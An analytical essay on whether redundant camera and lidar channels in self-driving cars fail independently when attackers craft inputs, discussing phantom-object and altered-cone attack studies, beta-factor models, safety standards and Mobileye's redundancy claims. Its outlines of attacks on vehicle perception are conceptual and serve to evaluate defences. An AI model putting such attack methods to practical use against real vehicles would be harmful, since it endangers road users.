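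They tested the attack without building the devices, by adding pictures of cars or pedestrians to 400 KITTI images and corresponding clusters of points to the lidar data. An attempt counted as a success if the detector reported the right type of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 342 of the 400 attempts (85.5%), with 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians.

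Khan and Hasan present this as evidence that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion. That conclusion holds only if their detector used the camera image, and it is doubtful that it did. They describe the detector as an early-fusion system based on PointPillars, and their theoretical argument assumes that it attaches image features to the lidar points. But their account of the experiment names no image network that could have produced those features, and PointPillars by itself reads only lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues list it as lidar-only, and Khan and colleagues, including Hasan, describe it the same way in their review.

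Khan and Hasan do not report a simple control in which the same points are added to the lidar data and the camera image is left unchanged. A success rate still near 85% would have shown that the false picture contributed nothing, while a fall to 5% would have shown that agreement between the sensors was essential. The caption of one of their illustrations attributes the detection of a phantom pedestrian to the added lidar points alone, which suggests that the success rate might have stayed high.

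The 342 detections therefore support only the narrower claim that this detector usually classifies a realistic cluster of points as a car or a pedestrian. Khan and Hasan took their phantoms from real objects in other KITTI scenes, so a working detector should recognise most of them.

Even this result depends on the detector's confidence threshold. The successful pedestrian phantoms had a median confidence of 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 would have cut the success rate for pedestrians from 83% to roughly 42%, although it might also have made the detector miss more real pedestrians.

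Coordinated signals could still be a serious threat. Hallyburton and colleagues found that some fusion systems rejected false lidar objects that had no match in the camera image, but a false image in the right place might get past this check. The experiment doesn't test that possibility, and it leaves out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as bright sunlight and the filters in car cameras that block much of the infrared light.

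### Few studies of fusion and few road tests

Little research has addressed these questions. The review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, and only seven of them concern systems that combine sensors. Two of the seven are about localization, or how a car works out its own position. The other five are about object detection: MSF-ADV, the rooftop objects by Tu and colleagues, the frustum attack, the camera patches and the boards for three sensors.

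By contrast, Khan and colleagues count 16 studies that propose using several sensors as a defence, and criticise them for giving no evidence that fusion would stop the attacks in question. More of the studies therefore recommend fusion as a defence than test attacks on it.

Only 15 of the 48 studies include any real-world testing, a category that covers more than driving on roads. The count is approximate because the review's table contains errors. For example, it lists no real-world test for Cheng and colleagues, who do report physical experiments, and it gives their data set as KITTI instead of nuScenes.

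The small number of successful attacks on fusion is only weak evidence that fusion is hard to defeat, because few studies have attempted such attacks. Khan and colleagues attribute this shortage partly to cost, since researchers need synchronised equipment, closed test tracks and access to commercial fusion software. The same costs also limit what is known about the danger, since most reported success rates come from recordings and simulations rather than from cars on a road.

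## Why a fixed common-cause fraction does not describe an attacker

Reliability engineers usually allow for common causes with a beta factor, a fixed fraction of each component's failure rate. An attack that defeats camera and lidar together is also a common cause, but its frequency depends on the attackers, not on how often the components fail by accident. A fixed fraction, even a larger one, therefore cannot represent it.

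### The beta-factor model

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model in 1975 for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. It divides a component's failure rate λ into a rate λ_I of failures that affect only that component and a rate λ_C of failures from common causes:

λ = λ_I + λ_C

β = λ_C / λ, and therefore λ_C = βλ.

Suppose two pressure sensors on a tank each fail ten times in a million hours, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as a technician calibrating both wrongly. The common-cause fraction β is then 0.05, and the sensors fail together about once in two million hours. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* points out that β is also the probability that a given component failure has a common cause.

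*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024) describes this model as the best-known and most widely used for common-cause failures. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and its Part 6 includes a method for estimating β. Engineers answer about 40 yes-or-no questions about such things as physical separation, diversity, staff training and control of the environment, then convert the total score into β. According to Rausand, the result is 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process the signals and 1% to 10% for sensors. The summary of Part 6 by IEC (2010) describes the method as covering "hardware-related" common causes, and the description of a draft revision, IEC (2025), uses the same term.

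The model assumes that the components are alike and fail at a constant rate, but a camera and a lidar are not alike. If the camera channel fails ten times per million hours and the lidar channel once, a β of 0.05 for the camera means 0.5 joint failures per million hours. That is half of the lidar's failures, so the lidar's β would have to be 0.5.

A common cause in this model also disables every component at once, so it never disables exactly two in a group of three, although an attacker needs only two to defeat a majority vote. The model was designed for components that stay broken until someone repairs them, so regular tests can reveal the failure. A camera channel that misses an altered traffic cone has no hardware fault and would pass a test a minute later.

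Even for hardware, β is hard to estimate. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed values between 11% and 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. For some types of equipment, certain installations had no common-cause failures while others had a great many. The study sorted causes into three categories: design, environment, and operation and maintenance. It had no category for sabotage.

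Theory also gives no reason to expect β to stay the same when components improve. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with Knight and Leveson's student programs. Pairs with one program from each university failed together on about 11 tests in a million, which is 30 times as often as independence predicts but one sixty-fourth as often as the average single program failed.

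Suppose better methods made every program fail 100 times less often. If joint failures stayed at 30 times the independent rate, as with a fixed c in the Mobileye researchers' inequality, they would become 10,000 times rarer. If they stayed at one sixty-fourth of the single-program rate, as with a fixed β, they would become only 100 times rarer. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that justifies either assumption.

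### A numerical comparison

In an invented example, two channels each fail by accident at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, with β = 0.05, so accidental common causes defeat both at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Someone also attacks the car once in 10⁶ hours of driving on average, and 75% of the attacks defeat both channels, so successful attacks occur at a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The table shows how various changes affect these rates.

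| Change | Accidental common causes, per hour | Successful attacks, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| λ halved | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β halved | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attacks ten times as frequent | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The beta-factor model predicts that joint failures will halve when a manufacturer halves λ, but the total falls by only 20%. A larger β chosen to cover both accidents and attacks would have to rise as the components improve. If unsuccessful attacks leave both channels working, this β would be about 12% of all channel failures in the first row and about 17% after the manufacturer halves λ. A value estimated for the old components is therefore too low for the new ones.

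Better channels may also be harder to attack, for example if the manufacturer uses adversarial training. But λ does not measure that improvement, so someone has to attack the new channels to find out whether the 75% has fallen.

In reliability engineering, Rausand distinguishes implicit modelling, in which β covers many causes together, from explicit modelling, in which a known cause such as lightning or a power cut has its own entry and probability. Explicit modelling suits attacks better, but the analyst must then estimate how often they occur and how often they succeed.

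### Inputs that ordinary driving almost never contains

Ordinary failure rates can't provide the 75%, because they depend on how often each input occurs in traffic. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary driving, A(x) its probability when an attacker chooses the inputs, and J the joint failure region. If each channel always gives the same result on the same input, then

P(both fail in ordinary driving) = Σ P(x), summed over all x in J

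P(both fail under attack) = Σ A(x), summed over all x in J.

The channels and the region J are the same in both lines. If no input is more than M times as common under attack as in ordinary driving, joint failures are at most M times as common. This limit is useful for changes in the weather. If no input becomes more than ten times as common in a foggy winter, joint failures don't either.

The limit is useless against an attacker. Suppose a traffic cone with dents that hide it from both channels occurs by accident on one demand in a billion. An attacker can make it occur on every demand by placing such a cone in the road, so M is a billion. If the cone stays hidden despite small changes in distance and light, the attack succeeds almost every time. As long as J contains something the attacker can bring about, the rarity of that thing in traffic matters only if it makes it harder for the attacker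 to find.

An attacker could still find inputs that defeat both channels even if the channels failed independently. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, both fail on one demand in a million, so J, the set of inputs that defeat both, is not empty. It would be empty only if the channels' failure regions did not overlap.

### The argument from diversity, step by step

Step 1, that the channels are diverse, remains true under attack because it describes how the manufacturer built them. Step 2, that diverse channels fail independently on ordinary inputs, is a claim about averages over traffic, and an attacker replaces that traffic. Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) make the same distinction for groups of servers in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* They consider independence a reasonable assumption for accidents, because good components seldom fail,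 but not for intrusions, because someone may coordinate attacks on several servers.

Steps 3 and 4, on transfer and joint attacks, concern altered inputs, so a million more hours of ordinary test driving would provide almost no evidence for them. Step 5 is the claim that no practicable object can mislead different sensors at once, so a single such object refutes it, however rare it is in traffic. Cao and colleagues printed a miniature cone that does this, at least at close range. Step 6 is the claim that fusion adds no weakness. It affects how many inputs are dangerous, because some fused detectors fail when only the camera is misled.

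Step 7 multiplies the attack's chances of defeating each channel. This is correct only if an attack that defeats one channel is no more likely than other attacks to defeat the second. Differences in skill among attackers are enough to violate this condition. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who defeat each channel 90% of the time, and the other half are amateurs who do so 10% of the time. Each channel then fails in 50% of attacks, so multiplication predicts that both fail in 25%. Even if the two results are independent for any given attacker, both channels fail in 41% of attacks (the average of 81% and 1%). Differences in skill have the same effect here as differences in input difficulty have on accidental failures.

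### Attackers with limited means, and a weakness shared by a fleet

Multiplying the channels' miss rates can still give the correct joint miss rate when an attacker can reach only one sensor. Suppose paint defeats the camera channel on 90% of attempts but does not change the lidar's data, so the lidar channel still misses its usual one obstacle in a thousand. Both channels then miss the painted object on 0.09% of attempts.

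But the attacker chooses when to act, so the calculation needs the lidar's miss rate in the conditions the attacker would choose. If the lidar misses 5% of obstacles in thick fog, the same paint succeeds on 4.5% of attempts on a foggy night, 50 times as often. The calculation also assumes that the car responds to an obstacle that only the lidar detects, so it doesn't apply to the fused detectors that Cheng and colleagues defeated through the camera.

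An attacker who knows nothing about the networks has to guess, so the size of the joint failure region matters again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For an attacker who dents cones, s is the rate at which both networks miss dented cones, not intact ones. In tests by Cao and colleagues, random dents hid a cone from both networks in 8% of recorded scenes. At that rate, ten cones with different dents would give a 57% chance that at least one goes undetected by both networks in a single frame.

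Not knowing the perception networks is an obstacle for an attacker, because guessing on a real road is slow and conspicuous. But the attacker may not have to guess, since attacks computed on downloaded networks sometimes transfer and the frustum attack requires no knowledge of the networks.

When a whole fleet shares a weakness, the average number of failures can be misleading. Suppose 100,000 cars with the same software drive a total of 40 million hours a year. At 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, accidental common causes produce about 20 joint failures a year, and nearly always between 10 and 30. Suppose the software also has a hidden weakness with a 1% chance of being discovered each year, and that attackers would use it successfully 2,000 times before the manufacturer could repair it. These attacks would also cause an average of 20 failures a year, but most years would have none. Even with the weakness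 present, there is a 90% chance of going ten years without an attack, so such a record would be little reassurance.

### Deliberate attacks and probability

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still has a place in security despite these objections. Some engineers once made a similar argument against applying probability to software failures, because those failures were "systematic". A program with a fault does fail every time the same conditions recur, but nobody knows which conditions will occur next or which faults remain, so the failures that users experience over time are still unpredictable.

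They apply the same distinction to attacks. "Deliberate" describes how a failure is caused, not the process by which failures occur over time, which remains uncertain for both the attacker and the owner.

For a one-off event, a probability can express a degree of belief rather than a frequency from repeated trials. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" has already made a judgement about likelihood, and stating it as a probability opens it to criticism. Even a rough model can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions.

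A manufacturer has to decide how much to spend on protection without being certain about attacks, so it needs some probability distribution over them. It must base that distribution on evidence about attackers and the system. The need for a distribution doesn't justify using failure rates from ordinary driving.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that models for security may differ from those for reliability. They suggest the time until the first successful intrusion as one measure, because the pattern of intrusions changes once someone has found a weakness and others exploit it until the owner repairs it. They also acknowledge that data quality varies greatly. Vandalism by large numbers of people may be regular enough to forecast, whereas past data are almost useless for predicting a single attack by a hostile government. The method remains valid in the second case, but its numbers come mostly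 from expert judgement.

### Measuring attacks by effort

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate the probability of a successful attack from the attacker's effort instead of the hours a system has run. They study an electric motor controlled through three communication channels with a majority vote. Each channel encrypts its messages, so an attacker must find the secret keys of two channels to forge commands.

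The attacker tries possible keys one at a time and can tell when one is right. Let T be the number of possible keys, t the number the attacker can try, and τ = t/T. If all three channels use the same key, the attacker succeeds with probability τ.

If the keys are different and chosen independently, the best strategy is to search for one key until it is found and then start on another. The first key turns up at attempt r with probability 1/T, leaving t − r attempts for the second. Adding up all the possibilities gives, for τ up to 1,

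P(two keys found) = Σ (1/T) × (t − r)/T, summed over r from 1 to t, which is approximately τ²/2.

An attacker who splits effort equally among the three channels does worse, succeeding with a probability of about τ²/3. The table shows the effort the best strategy takes, where 1 is a complete search for one key.

| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
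|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 times |

Different keys therefore help most when each key is hard to find, and help little against an attacker who can try every possible value of one key. The same should apply to perception. If an attacker with full knowledge can defeat each channel almost every time, defeating two takes more work, but the attacker will probably still succeed.

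The formula also gives a lower risk than the usual calculation for accidental failures. If each of three channels fails independently with a small probability q, a majority fails with probability of about 3q². That is six times the formula's result of q²/2 for an attacker whose effort would find a single key with probability q. Effort spent on one key is no longer available for another, whereas accidents can happen to all the channels at once.

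This result depends on the keys being unrelated, and Gashi and colleagues note that the calculation changes if finding one key makes the next easier to find. Transfer between networks has that effect. In an invented extension of their model, defeating the first channel also defeats the second with probability h, and otherwise the attacker has to search again. The chance of defeating both is then

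hτ + (1 − h)τ²/2.

For τ = 0.02 and no transfer, the chance of success against both channels is 0.02%, a hundredth of the chance against one. With 10% transfer, it is about 0.22%, roughly eleven times as high. The model fits a joint attack on two networks even less well, because the same computation makes progress against both.

Gashi and colleagues also consider flaws that an attacker knows about and the buyer doesn't. Suppose a buyer can choose from five encryption products, one of which has a fatal flaw. If the buyer uses one product in all three channels, there is a 20% chance that all three are open to attack. With three different products, at most one channel can have the flaw, so an attacker can't use it to forge a majority. But the chance that at least one channel has the flaw rises to 60%, which matters if attackers can do harm through a single channel, for example by reading secret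 messages. Similarly, if a car brakes when any one channel reports an obstacle, an attacker needs to fool only one channel to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

If more than half of the available products are flawed, using three different ones makes a successful majority attack more likely than using one product in all three channels. Using two products, one of them in two channels, leaves the risk of a majority attack at the original 20%, because a flaw in the product used twice is enough to compromise a majority.

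The 20% describes the buyer's uncertainty at the time of purchase, not the share of systems that will have the flaw. If a manufacturer makes the choice once for a whole fleet, either every car has the flaw or none does.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism have disagreed about the same issue. Probabilistic risk assessment, developed for nuclear plants and other engineered systems, calculates the risk of an accident from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used a related formula for terrorism:

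risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does.

Cox objected in 2008 that threat and vulnerability are not independent. Suppose an attack would succeed 10% of the time at each of nine sites and 90% of the time at a tenth. The average vulnerability is 18%, but an attacker who knows the sites will choose the tenth and succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability ignores the covariance between them, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two channels that tend to fail on the same inputs.

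In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the department's assessment of bioterrorism and recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and respond to them. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox argued that attackers may know things that defenders don't, so even unbiased experts can assign probabilities very different from those the attackers act on. They recommended decisions that work reasonably well across many possible probabilities.

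In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues argued that probability has a role because the defender is uncertain about what terrorists will do. They did not expect any single method to be sufficient. Their position is close to Littlewood and Strigini's and compatible with much of the criticism. A defender can assign a probability to an attack, but has to reconsider it whenever the defences change, because attackers may move to another target or method.

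### Claims that survive when restated

A probabilistic claim about attacks has to specify how often people attempt them, what resources they have, and how often such attempts succeed. For several kinds of attack,

rate of successful attacks = Σ aᵢ × sᵢ(e), summed over the kinds of attack i,

where aᵢ is the number of attempts of kind i per hour, and sᵢ(e) is the share that defeats the system when attackers spend effort e.

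Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each category of attack. They also give a limit that holds even if the channels don't fail independently. For each category, the rate at which both channels fail together can't exceed the lower of their individual failure rates. The table gives invented figures for a car that stops if either channel detects an obstacle.

| Kind of attack | Camera channel misses | Lidar channel misses | Both miss, at most |
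|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Laser aimed at the lidar | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Altered shape | 80% | 75% | 75% |

If past attackers used only paint and lasers, at most 1% of their attempts defeated both channels. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix of attacks. If they all switch to altered shapes, up to 75% of attempts could defeat both channels, even though the car hasn't changed. An average over past attacks is therefore no more reliable than a fixed β, and a cautious manufacturer would use the figure for the worst feasible kind of attack.

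| Claim based on ordinary failures | Does it hold under attack? | Claim that evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels that each miss one obstacle in a thousand both miss one in a million | No, because the rates come from ordinary inputs | A stated kind of attack defeats both channels on a measured share of attempts |
| Common causes account for 5% of each channel's failures | No, because the number of attacks doesn't depend on λ | Attacks have their own rate: attempts per hour × share that succeed |
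| Millions of trials without a joint failure show that joint failures are rare | Only for inputs like those in the trials | Testers with stated knowledge, equipment and time did not find a successful attack |
| A second channel multiplies the attacker's work | Only if defeating one channel doesn't help against the other | A joint attack requires a measured amount of additional effort |
| A channel that the attack can't reach keeps its ordinary miss rate | Yes, for the conditions the attacker chooses | The attack's success rate × the other channel's miss rate in those conditions |

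The attempt rate is usually the least certain of these quantities. The comparison above assumed one attack per 10⁶ hours, but it could just as well have assumed one per 10⁴ or one per 10⁸, which would make successful attacks a hundred times more or less frequent. A claim that successful attacks occur less than once in 10⁹ hours is therefore hard to defend if it relies on attacks being rare.

Comparisons between designs are easier to defend. If a new design lowers the success rate of the same attacks from 75% to 30%, it prevents 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded, however often attackers try. This holds as long as attackers keep using the same methods with the same effort. If they can switch to a method that still succeeds 75% of the time, the improvement may disappear.

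## What independence claims in driving-safety arguments cover

Evidence about attacks refutes a claim of independence only if the claim covers attacks. A developer who says that two channels seldom fail together in ordinary driving may be right, even if both can fail to detect an altered traffic cone. A fair test of the argument from diversity therefore depends on the claims made by developers and in standards.

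### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye makes its argument from redundancy in several public documents. One of them, the web page *True Redundancy*, describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. Each subsystem has to detect everything relevant and build its own complete model of the surroundings. The production car combines the two subsystems, with the camera subsystem as its backbone. It has three kinds of sensor but only two channels, because radar and lidar share one.

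The promised benefit is less test driving. According to the page, a car that merges its sensor data early needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation, repeated after every software update, while two separate subsystems need tens of thousands of hours. Mobileye's December 2020 post *AV safety demands True Redundancy* gave a smaller contrast, with tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

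The larger contrast matches the figures in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, by Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in T hours takes about 3T hours without a failure. That is 30,000 hours for a subsystem with T = 10⁴ and 300 million hours for a whole car with T = 10⁸.

Weast multiplies the two subsystems' hours between failures, 10⁴ each, to get 10⁸, but the result depends on the unit of time. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10⁴, both fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours. If he had counted in minutes, both would fail in the same minute only once in 6 × 10⁹ hours. His figure is therefore cautious if failures last only seconds. Counting missed obstacles instead of hours avoids the problem, because whether both subsystems miss the same obstacle doesn't depend on a unit of time.

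Mobileye's wording on independence has changed. In 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* assumed only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, and proposed a majority vote of three. The amount of test data needed grows with the square root of c, so each subsystem would need ten times as many examples if c were 100 instead of 1. Weast treats two subsystems as independent. Mobileye's current methodology page says that separating the subsystems by type of sensor "increases the 'independence'", in the sense that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the subsystems' separate probabilities. Using that product assumes full independence (c = 1), which is a stronger claim than increased independence.

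These arguments cover accidental causes of failure, such as mud on a lens, metal plates on the road, fog and heavy rain. They don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses, so an object designed to evade both camera and lidar doesn't refute True Redundancy. But for the same reason, the product of the two miss rates is not a valid measure of protection against attack.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argued that a low failure rate is essential but "not sufficient". They also want manufacturers to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about which risks they consider reasonable. Under that principle, a manufacturer would have to state whether it considers the risk from a hostile object at the roadside reasonable.

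### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken wire or a software fault. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A manufacturer may split a strict requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. For example, two channels developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement if they are sufficiently independent.

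To show this, engineers look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or software library, and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. This search is mainly qualitative, so passing it doesn't establish that the channels' failures are statistically independent, and it gives no value for c.

A camera network that works as designed can still miss a pedestrian in the dark. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 doesn't cover this well, because it takes the intended function as given and addresses only departures from it. ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms that are working as designed. An altered traffic cone exploits such a limit, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A car's failure to detect a dented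 cone therefore falls under ISO 21448 if a passing lorry caused the dents, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker made the same dents on purpose.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer lists possible threats and rates each by the damage it could do and how feasible it is. One method rates feasibility roughly by the effort an attack takes, based on the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. But the standard doesn't prescribe particular tests, so analysts who don't list a joint attack on camera and lidar as a threat have no reason to test one.

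Two other documents leave manufacturers similar freedom. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) but sets no maximum failure rate. A manufacturer can include joint attacks in its safety case, but the standard doesn't limit how often they may succeed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that the manufacturer has already divided the vehicle's risk target into error rates for each AI component. If the manufacturer did so by multiplying error rates, which assumes that the components fail independently, a network can meet its assigned rate without anyone having tested that assumption.

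Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A different paragraph of the article lists redundancy as a way to achieve robustness against errors and faults, but the article doesn't require anyone to test whether the redundancy survives an attack. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars that need EU type approval, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules about AI safety components.

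### Validation targets for separate channels

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce test driving, including an approach from an annex of ISO 21448 for redundant channels. The manufacturer divides the system's permitted failure rate into a target for each channel, then tests each channel against its target. For the statistics, the review refers to two models from earlier work by Berk and colleagues.

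The binomial model assumes independent failures. If each of n channels fails with probability p, then

P(exactly k fail) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The beta-binomial model lets the miss probability vary from one input to the next according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. It is in effect Eckhardt and Lee's model with a particular shape for the difficulty function. For two channels, it gives the same joint miss probability as before, p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is now the average miss probability across inputs.

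The targets depend heavily on the choice of model. The table shows what each of two channels must achieve if the pair may miss at most one obstacle in a million. The last column shows how many miss-free trials each channel needs to establish this with 95% confidence overall.

| Correlation ρ | Permitted miss rate per channel | Miss-free trials per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binomial) | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 |
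| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 370,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600,000 | 2.2 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the testing task ten times as large. At a correlation of 0.6, testing the two separately saves little over testing the pair directly, which takes about three million trials. This fits Gottschalk and colleagues' conclusion that redundancy doesn't necessarily solve the testing problem.

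The manufacturer also has to know the correlation. Joint misses are so rare that measuring it directly would require the testing that the method was supposed to avoid. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate it another way, for example from less serious errors that occur more often. Using those errors requires another assumption, that serious errors are no more strongly correlated than minor ones.

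A framework by Werling and colleagues supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of the same 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. Assuming the sensors' misses are independent, they calculate that the car would fail to brake for about 11 pedestrians in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a whole would take about 100 times as much data.

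They make this assumption only "in this first analysis", because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Their validation process includes a separate step for dependent performance. The example gives only each sensor's total misses. If the one pedestrian that the second sensor missed was also among the two that the third missed, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. Engineers can check for shared misses without extra tests when the same recordings are used to test all the sensors.

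All these targets concern test driving on real roads, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the routes have to cover the situations a car can reasonably be expected to meet. The basic statistical model assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant average rate. Attackers break both assumptions when they learn of a weakness and use it repeatedly. A beta-binomial model fitted to test drives can allow for correlation caused by fog or darkness, but the drives contain almost no altered objects, so they provide little data for estimating an attacker's effect.

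Driving data can even suggest the opposite of what an attack would do. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives an example, with invented probabilities, in which a camera network detects brightly lit objects more reliably because bright light usually comes with good weather. If someone raises the brightness without changing the weather, detection gets worse. A manufacturer that used road recordings to judge the effect of an attacker shining a lamp on an obstacle might easily conclude that the lamp helps the camera.

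### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

Engineers often split a safety proof into parts. In an assume-guarantee proof, they show that each component's output meets a guarantee as long as its input meets certain assumptions. For example, they might prove that perception reports obstacles, that the planner commands a stop if it receives such a report, and that the brakes stop the car if they receive the command.

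Such a chain doesn't need independence. If the three components break their guarantees with probabilities of at most 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per obstacle, the probability that at least one does so is at most the sum, 1.11 × 10⁻⁶. This holds however strongly the failures are correlated, because any overlap between them only lowers the true probability. The same rule applies to confidence. If two tests each have a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a bad component, the chance that at least one does so is at most 5%. The addition rule still holds under attack, but the total may be wrong if the attack makes the individual probabilities wrong.

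With redundant channels, the proof needs the probability that both fail:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

This multiplication is always valid, but neither channel's own guarantee gives the last factor, so the proof needs an assumption about the pair. Assuming independence lets the engineer replace the last factor with the second channel's ordinary failure probability. Mobileye's constant c is a weaker assumption. Without any such assumption, the only upper bound on the probability that both channels fail is the more reliable channel's own failure probability.

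ISO 21448 uses the same kind of multiplication to relate a car's behaviour to actual harm:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(severe outcome),

where each probability is conditional on the step before it. Suppose another car follows closely in 10% of cases when a car brakes for no reason, half of those cases lead to an unavoidable collision, and one collision in five injures someone. Then 1% of these braking events cause an injury. If one injury per 10⁸ kilometres is acceptable, so is one such braking event per 10⁶ kilometres.

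No step requires independence, but each factor must be conditional on everything that has already happened. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the annex for using these conditional probabilities incorrectly, and points out that they need their own validation because they can depend on the system. They can also depend on an attacker, who can raise the first factor from 10% to 100% by waiting until a lorry is close behind before creating a ghost. In that case, 10% of the braking events cause an injury.

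Two channels may also share an assumption. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the bridge between a proof about a model and a claim about the real system. If the assumptions are false on the road, the guarantee may not hold there, however sound the proof is. Suppose both channels' guarantees assume that obstacles resemble those in their training data. Call this assumption A, and suppose that when it holds, the channels fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Then

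P(both fail) ≤ P(A is false) + p₁ × p₂.

If A is false for one obstacle in 100,000 and each channel otherwise misses one in a thousand, the bound is 11 in a million instead of one in a million. The chance that A is false accounts for ten of the eleven because it is added directly, while the channels' miss rates are multiplied together. An attacker who can make A false at will raises P(A is false) to 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability of failure.

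Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified. They excluded security research, so the survey doesn't show whether papers on attacks specify them more fully. But one of its categories covers assumed faults and tampering, so this kind of proof could include an assumption about attacks.

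"Independent" can also have a narrower meaning in a proof. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a machine-learning system with a simpler safety layer that engineers can verify. It defines two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Lane detection and obstacle detection can be independent in this sense even if they read the same sensors. This is enough for the paper's argument, which uses independence to show that an error in one function doesn't spread to the other, but low sun or an attacker's object could still mislead both.

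A formula can look like a claim of independence without being one. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, combine sensors' contributions with the formula

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …,

which is also the probability that at least one of several independent sensors works. For two sensors with a score of 0.9, it gives 0.99. But they state that this is a scoring rule rather than a probability, that it doesn't assume independence, and that engineers must model common causes separately. A critic who attacked them for assuming independence would be wrong, and so would a manufacturer who quoted the 0.99 as a detection rate.

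### A perception contract that names the attacks

An assume-guarantee statement for one component is often called a contract. A simple perception contract might read: "In approved driving conditions and with working sensors, at least one channel reports any obstacle in the lane early enough for the car to stop, except for one obstacle in a million." The table shows how a manufacturer could rewrite it to include attacks. The numbers are invented.

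| Part of the contract | Simple version | Version that names the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Approved driving conditions, working sensors | The same |
| Feasible set | Not specified | One stationary object of any colour, with its shape altered within stated limits |
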